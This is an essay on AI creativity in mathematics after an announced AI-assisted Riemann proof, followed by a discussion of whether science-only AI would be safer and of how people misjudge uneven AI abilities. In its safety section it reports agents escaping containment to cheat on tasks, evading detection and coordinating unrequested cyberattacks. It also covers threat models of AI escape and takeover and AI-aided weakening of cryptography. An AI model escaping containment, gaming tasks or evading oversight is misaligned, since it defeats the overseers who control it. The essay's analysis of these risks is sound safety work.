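The other result came in August, when Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman, using Claude, proved that more than 2/3 of the zeros lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of slightly more than 5/12. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, reached the same bound by building on two older papers, and asked whether someone could have combined them 26 years before Claude. Ye's proof suggests that the necessary ideas were available, although it is much easier to see that two papers fit together when you already know what they should prove.

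Both results are strong examples of combinational creativity. Specialists had the ingredients and good reasons to want each result, but hadn't found the combination. Neither result seems to have changed the framework.

The full proof is harder to judge. Bartosz Naskręcki's online atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the original version into three steps:

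1. Certain sums over the prime numbers stay below a limit of roughly √x over long ranges of x.
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would eventually push such a sum above the limit, so there are no zeros on that side.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none on the left either.

The atlas describes the second and third steps as well understood, so any fundamentally new mathematics is probably in the first, which uses chains of "theta lifts". A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, but these chains are startlingly long, with about √x lifts in a row, or roughly a thousand when x is a million.

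Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting this length. By his account, he and Claude had already combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, in a simplified setting. He then found the corresponding setting for the full problem, and Claude continued from there. Even if the central idea is a real innovation, it would be hard to say how much of it came from the model.

The form of the proof makes it harder still, because Alpöge released only the Lean code. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version would be 250,000 pages long, and that the true figure was about 60,000. Alpöge had made the proof long partly for fun and expected most of it to be unnecessary, so its length doesn't show how much new mathematics it contains.

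Others soon shortened and explained the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists several of these efforts. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein directed Claude and two other AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation, then produced a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola wrote a 73-page account that states which steps are taken on trust.

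On 2 December the mathematician Olga Holtz published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), a short derivation that draws on the shortened proof and Rubinstein's explanation. It covers the analytic part of the argument but does not derive one arithmetic bound. According to the atlas, the difficulty of the original proof also lies in its arithmetic, so the short derivation may omit the part we would most need to understand.

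The proof probably meets the second half of Tao's standard, since it combines methods that nobody had used for this purpose, though number theorists may disagree about whether the areas it draws on were unconnected before. It is too early to say whether the proof also contains a new type of mathematics. McBurnett records that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard said a few days after the announcement, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

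### What a proof is for

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), the philosophers of mathematics De Toffoli and Duede argued that a proof nobody can understand lacks what mathematicians want from proofs. An ordinary proof contains ideas that experts can grasp, discuss and use elsewhere, and it lets readers check the conclusion for themselves. De Toffoli and Duede think proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable to justify mathematical beliefs.

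De Toffoli and Duede want mathematicians to reconsider the common view that a formal proof, such as one in Lean, is the ideal. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value. For example, a proof with a small gap might introduce an idea that mathematicians use for decades, while a formally correct proof with millions of steps might teach them nothing.

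Tao (2026) made a related point in a July lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He argued that finding a proof is only the first stage of solving a problem. Mathematicians also have to verify the proof, explain it, accept it into their own work and put it into textbooks, where a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He noted that AI systems learn from the textbooks this process has produced.

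Part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument has a good reply. Lean lets people check the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic, because anyone with enough computing power can run the checking programs. They have to trust the programs instead, but De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians also trust colleagues' results in fields they don't know. The complaint about understanding is stronger, though it may not stay true for long, since McBurnett's list covers only ten days of work.

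Either way, the argument is about the value of proofs and gives little evidence about the ability of AI. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. A computer checked a huge number of cases, and Tao says no conceptually elegant proof has appeared since. Mathematicians found the proof unsatisfying without concluding that Appel and Haken were bad at mathematics. If finding the Riemann proof required creativity, that remains true even if the proof is unreadable.

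In August Tao found that AI models often explained mathematics poorly, dwelling on trivial points and hurrying past the most original part of an argument. This could be because the model doesn't recognise which part is original, or because developers have rewarded correct proofs much more than clear ones.

### Posing questions and moving the standard

Less than a week after the Riemann announcement, a researcher told Häggström that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, which is why it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, replied that people raise the standard each time AI meets it. He joked that once AI has surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the researcher will call this a simple engineering project and ask why AI hasn't colonised the galaxy.

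He also argued that AI could hardly meet the new standard yet. A question becomes as famous as the Riemann hypothesis through a social process that takes years, and the best models had been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. The history of the hypothesis supports him, because a critic in 1860, a year after Riemann posed it, could have said that Riemann had never posed a question of that stature.

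Häggström is right about the prestige of a question, but his argument explains only why we would lack evidence of AI posing good questions, whether or not it can. It doesn't show that it can. Changing a standard is also sometimes fair, because an achievement can reveal that a test measured less than people thought. Someone who took solving hard problems as proof of general creativity may have learned in 2026 that a system can do the first without having the second. It would be unfair to keep changing the standard while refusing to say in advance what would meet it.

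The August result gives a little evidence about posing questions. A person had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis, and according to TechSpot, 650 of its ideas led nowhere. Claude then turned to how many zeros it could show were on the line. Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product of the original request and says Claude volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

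According to Anthropic's record of the 54-hour session, one coordinating model gave other copies a target, a list of earlier reports to read and, usually, its own forecast of what they would find. It also required a control case, a function similar to zeta for which the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for this function had to contain a mistake. The use of earlier reports looks rather like the cumulative work that Tao had found missing in March.

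Switching from a problem you can't solve to a related one you can is a research skill. But mathematicians had been asking for decades what share of the zeros lies on the line, so Claude took the question from the literature rather than inventing it. The session is evidence of good judgement about what to try next, but much weaker evidence on whether a model can pose a question that opens up a new field.

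In September, Willison (2026) quoted a warning from Tao that AI is using up good open problems as if they were a non-renewable resource. This would be less worrying if AI systems could pose fruitful problems as well as they solve them.

### Experiments on research ideas

Famous proofs are a biased sample, because companies announce successes and rarely say how many attempts failed. Experiments that compare people and AI under the same conditions avoid this problem.

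The best-known study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle language. Of these, 49 each wrote a research proposal. A system based on a language model wrote proposals on the same topics, and another model edited all the proposals into a similar style. Expert reviewers then rated them without knowing who or what had written each one. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI proposals scored slightly lower for feasibility.

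This suggests that AI was already better at having new ideas, though reviewers could only guess whether the untested ideas would work. Most of the human participants had also come up with their proposal just for the study, and they may have kept their best ideas for themselves. The AI system repeated itself so much that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it produced on a topic were distinct.

Si and his colleagues therefore ran a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned AI or human ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a four-page paper about it. Experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The AI ideas' scores had fallen significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas no longer scored higher overall, and on many measures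 the human ideas scored higher.

The two studies suggest that the AI system was good at producing ideas that looked original but worse at producing ideas that held up in experiments. They tested a 2024 model in a single field, so they don't show how current models perform.

First Proof, a project that Tao describes in his essay, tested newer models on a different ability. Mathematicians contributed ten research problems that they had solved but whose solutions had never appeared online. Four AI systems attempted them, using models that were publicly available in May 2026, and experts refereed the answers. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Computing typically cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The models had to find their own methods, so the results are good evidence that they did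 more than recall solutions, but people had chosen the problems and knew they could be solved.

In the autumn, models did worse at tasks that required inventing or judging something. In Epoch AI's tests, they tended to reuse existing ideas and miss the key findings, and they fell far short of matching a newly published training method.

### A model that knows only the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Boden would call success psychological creativity, since the idea would be new to the model but not to history. The test's advantage is that we already know general relativity was an important idea.

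Many of the ingredients of general relativity existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that gravity and acceleration feel the same to someone inside a closed box. Riemann had developed a geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein still had to see that gravity could be the curvature of space and time, an idea that changed the framework of physics.

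The result would depend on how the testers ran the test. If they asked for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity, they would have posed the question themselves. If they collected 10,000 theories from the model and searched them for Einstein's, they would also be picking out the right theory themselves. Tao's conversation with Patel includes an example of why that matters. Johann Bode's rule for the distances of the planets seemed to be confirmed when astronomers discovered Uranus and Ceres, but Neptune didn't fit it at all. Kepler's law relating a planet's distance to the length of its year also rested on only about six data points, but it turned out to be right. A fair test would make the model choose one theory and defend it, perhaps by calculating Mercury's orbit, as Einstein did.

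The test also has practical difficulties. A few misdated documents could reveal the answer, as could conversations that modern people write for post-training. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers now use for pretraining, so the model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. Historians have begun to build such models. One version of Ranke-4B, for example, learned only from texts written up to 1913, but it would not be a fair test of what AI can discover, because it is tiny compared with leading models and its developers designed it for studying the past.

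So far, the evidence is strongest that models can solve problems people have posed. There is also good evidence that they can choose methods, at least when the method combines existing ones in a new way, as in the quasi-Riemann proof. Claude's change of direction in August is a modest sign that models can find worthwhile questions near the one they were given, but nobody has shown that they can pose questions that reshape a field. Recognising what matters is the most doubtful of the four abilities, because models did poorly at it in Epoch's tests and because it is the hardest to test. Tao told Patel that an idea's value depends partly on what other people later do with it, so developers may never be able to train this ability with the quick, automatic marking that worked well for proofs.

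## Whether an AI limited to science would be safer

If an AI can be much better at mathematics and science than at anything else, developers might build one that way on purpose. It could search for proofs, medicines and new materials, and it might be less dangerous than a system that was also good at persuasion or war. Whether it would be safer depends on the kind of harm. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI to do harm. In an accident, an AI causes harm that nobody intended, perhaps because of an error or a badly worded instruction. In loss of control, an AI acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it.

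The case for limiting AI to science is mainly about loss of control:

1. To escape human control for long, an AI would need many abilities, including predicting how people will react and carrying out plans over weeks or months.
2. An AI limited to science would lack some of these abilities.
3. It therefore could not escape human control for long, and would be safer than an AI without the limit.

This is an inability argument, one that concludes a system is safe because it lacks the abilities needed to cause a given harm. The claim that escape takes many abilities is plausible. Morris and colleagues point out that complex catastrophic actions rarely depend on one narrow skill. But an AI needs fewer abilities if it gets more help, and the conclusion that it would be "safer" is broader than the premises, which don't cover misuse or accidents.

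### Ways of limiting an AI

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a direct version of the idea, which he called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the inside of the network to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. A model that had never learned how people think would find it hard to trick them. Hubinger thought such a model could still be very valuable, because problems such as predicting how proteins fold require no knowledge of people. He worried that a model confined to technical problems might design a second AI that wasn't confined.

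*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gave a more detailed case for keeping AI ignorant of people. Suppose an AI designs a transport system for a new city, and experts inspect the plan before anyone builds it. If the AI knows nothing about human judgement, a plan that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it has an accurate model of the experts, the plan may look good because the AI has learned what they approve of. Ignorance also limits the damage from programming mistakes. An AI that accidentally pursues the opposite of its objective is much more dangerous if the objective concerns human preferences than if it concerns puzzles.

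Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that such ignorance would be hard to achieve. A transport system is for people, so it is difficult to describe the task without telling the AI something about them, and abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. Today's leading models don't meet the condition, because in the first stage of training they learn to predict human writing. The narrow geometry program AlphaGeometry came much closer, because its language model learned from computer-generated problems.

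Keeping an AI ignorant of people also has a safety drawback. When Garrabrant later discussed the idea with another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, the main counterargument was that it prevents people from overseeing the AI's thinking. An AI that adjusts to people's corrections will learn about the people who make them.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 limiting each system's task instead of its knowledge. He argued that advanced AI could consist of many separate services, such as translating a document, designing a circuit or testing a program. Each would have a definite job and a limited amount of time and computing power. Together they could do whatever a single general AI could, including developing new services, but none would need long-term goals. Drexler thought that people expect a single, self-interested AI partly because they are used to animals.

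Companies could build AI as separate services, but customers often want one system that can complete a whole job, because otherwise somebody has to connect the services. A chain of services can also behave like an agent even if no single service does. If one service proposes plans, another predicts their results and a third carries out the best one, the combination pursues a goal.

### A predictor without goals

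Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to limit what an AI tries to do without limiting what it can understand. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that AI research, including his own, had long taken human intelligence as its model, and asked whether it was still wise to imitate people along with their biases and capacity for deception. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

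LawZero is working on what Bengio calls a Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system with two parts, one that generates theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Both track their uncertainty. The name is slightly misleading, because the system could answer questions on any subject, including people. Its safety is supposed to come from having no preference about what happens, rather than from the ignorance that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

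Later papers call the central component the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how it would act as a guardrail for an AI agent. If the agent proposes installing a software patch, the Predictor estimates the probability of various harmful results, and a separate program allows the installation only if the estimates are below limits that people have set. For example, suppose that 2% of similar patches cause a serious fault, and that a certain warning sign appears in 90% of the faulty patches and 10% of the others. When a patch shows the sign, the probability that it is faulty is:

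(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

With a limit of 1%, the program would block the patch. A probability that accounts for the evidence in this way is called a Bayesian posterior, and LawZero wants to train the Predictor to approximate this probability for any statement.

Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. First, the developers label statements in the training data by source. A company's claim that its product is safe is recorded as a fact about what the company said, and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether the product is safe. An ordinary language model instead learns to continue the company's text in the company's voice. Second, the training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. A forecaster who profits from bank failures has a reason to predict one, because the prediction may start a panic, but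 the Predictor would have no such reason.

In July 2026 a team led by Bengio published a formal argument for this design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The team argues that a Predictor trained in this way can predict what agents will do without becoming an agent itself, and that the constraints which make it accurate also penalise coordinated deception. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that developers would need to change only the training objective and how they process the data. The argument covers how a system trained this way should behave, but doesn't show that a Predictor could match the leading models, much of whose recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that Bengio wants to avoid.

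The team also acknowledges that its guarantees don't stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. A user could easily list a thousand possible actions, ask for the probability that each would bankrupt a certain company, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The user would then have an excellent planner, even though the Predictor would have no goals of its own. Hubinger had noticed a related difficulty in 2020. A model that can identify the best action may have to search for it internally, so it is unclear whether prediction and planning can be fully separated.

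### Whether solving hard problems requires dangerous planning

A September 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, centred on whether a science-only AI would lack dangerous abilities. Ngo thought an AI could become far better than people at understanding the world while remaining much less inclined to act on it. For example, developers could train a system to prove theorems at well beyond human level, and it might never acquire goals about anything outside mathematics.

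Ngo's main reason was that humans are a misleading example. Evolution selected human brains for surviving in a harsh environment and gaining power within a group, but hardly for doing science. Because humans can do physics and also want power, we may wrongly assume that the two go together. Later that month, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he added that AI had already met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with much less generality than people had expected.

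Yudkowsky replied that solving hard problems and taking over the world have more in common than they appear to. Both require a mind to search through possible actions, predict the result of each and pick one that scores well. He compared the two abilities to driving a red car and driving a blue car. A system trained only on red cars would drive blue ones almost as well. Humans are an example of abilities carrying over in this way, because brains that evolved to make stone tools and deal with other people can also design cars and prove theorems.

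They were closer on mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that a fairly shallow system could prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a huge memory for patterns with a deep search. He expected science to be more dangerous for three reasons. First, people have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a proof. Second, an AI doing science has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it needs a model of that world. Third, designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because it means finding an action whose result will distinguish between hypotheses. An AI that only analysed data from other people's experiments would be somewhere in between.

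Ngo thought an AI could have a little of this ability without having much. He imagined a system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might reason brilliantly within that time but lose track of what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training had rewarded a longer memory. Yudkowsky answered that systems can exceed such limits. For instance, one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) could handle passages of about 4,000.

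They also disagreed about whether a limited AI would be useful enough. Yudkowsky believed other groups would soon build dangerous AI, so a safe system would help only if it could do something powerful enough to stop them. He thought it would be easy to build a safe system that couldn't do this. Ngo hoped a limited AI could do research on making AI safe, but Yudkowsky thought such research would require much more dangerous abilities than proving theorems, including a detailed understanding of human psychology.

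The results since then don't settle the debate, because nobody has trained a science-only system to the level of the best models. The systems that solved the famous problems of 2026 had learned from human writing and could also do office work, though unevenly. This fits Yudkowsky's view that abilities tend to develop together, but developers had deliberately trained these systems for many kinds of work, so they are weak evidence of what a model trained only on theorems would learn. Deliberate training is also making Ngo's example of an AI that loses track after a week less relevant to leading systems. A model may have this limit if developers never train it to stay on task for longer, but they have strong commercial reasons to do so.

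### The Riemann proof as a warning

In 2021, Yudkowsky's example of a relatively safe task was producing a machine-readable proof of a famous conjecture. Claude and Alpöge's Riemann proof in November 2026 was very close to this, yet he called it a warning sign. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, he compared it to a company announcing that it had made "a million tons of 15% enriched uranium". Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, so the company's product would not be an immediate threat, but the same process might soon produce something that was.

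The two positions are compatible. In 2021 Yudkowsky described a specialised system that never understood mathematics very deeply. In 2026 he worried about a method for making AI good at anything with a definite test, including AI research. He added that people could have dismissed earlier results by suggesting that AI had picked famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem most often named in advance.

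The comparison with uranium is vivid but partly circular. Most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it is enriched to 15%, and physicists can calculate how much remains. Nobody can make that calculation for AI, because it is unclear whether the remaining steps are like the earlier ones.

Williams thinks the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. If so, the model is probably not about to become superhuman at everything. That would be less reassuring about Yudkowsky's specific fear, because much of AI research consists of mathematics and coding, and a model that is bad at other tasks could still speed up the development of its successors.

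Williams also recalls a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. In the story, a purely mathematical goal leads to disaster because the AI has very broad abilities and no limit on how it may use them. Limiting an AI's goals to science would therefore not be enough without also limiting its abilities or its permitted actions.

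Nothing like this happened in November. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, drew the opposite lesson from Yudkowsky's. Snider agreed that AI was advancing quickly, but thought it had become superhuman at research before it could act with broad independence in the real world, which he called "a lucky ordering for safety". He noted that Claude had worked on the problem for long periods without giving up and, as far as anyone knows, without breaking into a university's computers to look for ideas.

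One commenter on Snider's essay asked how research differs from real-world independence if only a robot body is missing. The question is fair, because an agent that can use a computer unsupervised for weeks can already do many things besides mathematics. Snider also calls the ordering a coincidence, since the companies are training their models for independence as well. Even if he is right, the advantage might not last long.

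Other agents had behaved much worse a few months earlier. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) described incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated on cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The incidents show that an AI can cause trouble outside its task while trying to do well at it. They are not evidence about how an AI limited to science would behave, because these agents had no such limit.

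### Whether gaps make a system dependent or reckless

Morris and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the risks of a highly uneven system. The first is that it may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across different areas without people to fill its gaps. People would then be closely involved in its work, so it might be less likely to escape their control than a system with more even abilities. The second is that it may have superhuman skill in one area without the common sense to use it safely, and might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that followed instructions too literally.

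The way people used AI for research in 2026 gives some support to the first hypothesis. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. But their involvement is a safeguard only if they understand what they are contributing to. A technician who mixes chemicals according to an AI's instructions fills a gap in its abilities but may not know what the mixture is for. Developers can also fill gaps without people by connecting an uneven model to tools or to other models with different strengths.

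To illustrate the second hypothesis, suppose a laboratory asks an AI to find the cheapest way to make a drug. The AI finds a method that releases a poisonous gas, but doesn't mention the gas because nobody asked about it. An AI that knew more about people would realise that the laboratory cares about its staff's safety. The ignorance about people that Kumar and Garrabrant recommend could therefore make this kind of accident more likely. It might also make the mistake easier to catch, because an AI without a model of its inspectors would be less able to produce a bad plan that looked good to them.

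The hypotheses are compatible, since the same gaps in ability could make loss of control less likely and accidents more likely. Both still need evidence, and Morris and colleagues call for research on how measures of unevenness relate to real-world risks. Researchers could, for example, compare models with similar average abilities but different degrees of jaggedness, and record how often each causes harm and how often a person prevents it. The results might depend less on how uneven a system is overall than on which abilities it lacks, since a model that is bad at drawing could have the same jaggedness index as one that is bad at noticing danger.

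### Harm without broad ability

Cryptography shows how a purely mathematical ability can be dangerous. Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Someone who finds a much faster way to solve them can break the encryption without knowing anything about the people who use it.

By the summer of 2026, AI was contributing to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) mentions two academic results in the field that Anthropic published in July. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models had helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. According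 to the statement, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

The companies' models are not limited to science, but the essential step was mathematical, and a model trained only on science could still take it. Developers would have to exclude the relevant mathematics too, which would be difficult because the same number theory has many harmless uses. A criminal with a method for breaking a code could supply everything else, including the motive, the choice of victim and the means of intercepting messages. Limiting AI to science therefore does little to prevent this kind of misuse, or the misuse of chemistry or biology research that could help someone make a weapon. The limit would do more to prevent fraud and political manipulation, which depend on understanding people.

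An uneven AI could also cause harm by speeding up AI research. Morris and colleagues note that earlier work found that engineering, the work of turning ideas into working programs, greatly slows machine learning research. A model that was very good at coding could speed up this work even if it had few original ideas. It might also schedule experiments and use computer chips more efficiently, which would give researchers more computing power without new hardware.

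Weaknesses elsewhere would slow the process but not stop it. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time in a typical project, and AI makes it ten times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The project then needs 40% + 6% = 46% of the original time, so research goes slightly more than twice as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, research could go only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest. But the models that come out of this research may be better at the rest, and their developers need not limit them to science. So even if a limited AI could never escape human control itself, it could help people build a more capable AI that might.

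Whether this would be worth the risk depends partly on how much the limited AI could also contribute to safety. Hubinger thought that his STEM AI could not help with alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, because it must not think about people. It would then advance technology without improving our understanding of how to control it. Snider is more hopeful. He suggests that an AI able to work through a proof spread over 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network. A science-only AI could do some of this work, but deciding which features are signs of deception requires some knowledge of what deception is. Another commenter on Snider's essay doubted that robust alignment is possible. The commenter thought that if it is much harder than proving the Riemann hypothesis, an AI capable of that proof would help build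 stronger AI long before it could help make AI safe.

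## Errors in judging what AI can do from what people can do

To decide whether an AI is too limited to be dangerous, people need to know what it can do. They can't test it on everything, so they watch it succeed or fail at a few tasks and predict how it would do on others, much as a driving examiner judges a candidate after a short drive around town. This works for judging people because human abilities cluster. For example, a candidate who can't stop at a red light almost certainly can't handle a motorway in heavy rain.

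An invented example shows why it may not work for AI. Suppose 100 people and 100 AI systems attempt an easy task, counting the letters in a long word, and a hard one, finding a security flaw in a program. In both groups, 80 pass the easy task and 39 pass the hard one. The groups differ only in how the results overlap:

| | Pass the hard task | Fail the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass the easy task | 38 | 42 |
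| People who fail the easy task | 1 | 19 |
| AI systems that pass the easy task | 32 | 48 |
| AI systems that fail the easy task | 7 | 13 |

Before we see any results, the chance of passing the hard task is 39% in either group. It drops to 5% (1 in 20) for a person who fails the easy task, but only to 35% (7 in 20) for an AI system that fails it. Someone who judged the AI systems by the human half of the table would dismiss all 20 that can't count letters, including seven that can find the flaw.

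### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such predictions. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The resulting dataset contains 18,972 of these judgements, covering questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, moral philosophy and arithmetic.

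For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. They revised them mainly when the questions seemed related, and more often after a wrong answer than a right one. Vafa and his colleagues trained a small language model to predict the revisions. It predicted, for example, that people who saw a model fail a basic question about colour would probably doubt its answers on advanced chemistry, but that a correct answer about colour would make little difference.

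They then used these predictions to test how well eight models' results matched what people would expect. When wrong answers were treated as no worse than missed opportunities, GPT-4 came first, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When a user would need to be 99% sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. GPT-4 could answer more questions, but its successes led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and depends on predicted beliefs, so it is better evidence that this reversal can happen than of how much harm it does.

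An example from the same paper shows how a better model can perform worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem may give it all their calculus problems. It will then make more mistakes than the first model, which the user trusts only with arithmetic.

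*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) explains such judgements with what it calls the ability model. People assume that everyone has one level of ability within a subject and that every task has one level of difficulty. Failing an easy task then strongly suggests low ability, and passing a hard one strongly suggests high ability. Designers of school tests make similar assumptions about pupils, with good reason. People go wrong when they assume that whatever is hard for people is also hard for AI.

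In August 2023 Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about one in five of the problems people found easy and about one in five of those they found hard. Participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder, although difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions about other people. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

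Experience didn't fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between having a person or an AI answer a problem, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of both. Participants then chose who would answer ten more problems of each kind. Giving people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". This experiment had just 117 participants, but it suggests that making AI seem human encourages people to judge it by human standards.

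People can also trust an AI too little for the same reason. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, which is a mistake a person could make, or it might discuss baby food, which is a stranger mistake. Among parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. Yet most of the chatbot's answers were very useful.

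Several other studies have similar findings. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who ended one task with 10 points more confidence in an AI started the next with 3 to 4 points more, even when the tasks were unrelated. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people lowered an AI's rating by about 30 points when it missed someone near the tracks who was barely visible, and by about 12 points more when the person was easy to see. The harsher rating may be sensible here, because a human driver would have noticed the more visible person.

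A larger experiment did not find the expected effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen them on complex diagrams bid 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

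Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. People don't distrust a calculator because it can't hold a conversation. The pattern in their experiment was fairly easy to see, whereas a chatbot's failures are scattered across thousands of possible tasks. When people have little else to go on, they may therefore judge AI by what humans find difficult.

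### Whether human difficulty predicts AI errors

These habits would do little damage if AI found the same tasks hard as people do, but the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested models released up to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. Unlike Dreyfuss and Raux, Zhou and colleagues found that models made more errors on tasks people considered harder. This may be because the tasks they tested covered a wider range of difficulty, including sums with up to 100 digits.

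But with few exceptions, the models made mistakes even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at tasks of medium or high difficulty, and still often failed easy ones. A user who has seen a model correctly add two 50-digit numbers is unlikely to check its answer to 3,913 + 92. The newer models also tended to give plausible wrong answers where older ones had avoided answering, and people who checked the answers often accepted the wrong ones.

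Models make far fewer mistakes when they reason before answering, but how hard a problem is for people still only weakly predicts which problems the models get wrong. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, compared models' accuracy on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's university entrance exam with the failure rates of a very large number of students. The students' failure rate explained 27% of the variation in models' accuracy from problem to problem when the models had to answer immediately, and 18% when they could reason first. Extra reasoning also did some harm. On 11 of the 204 easier problems, one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right when it answered immediately but wrong after reasoning at length.

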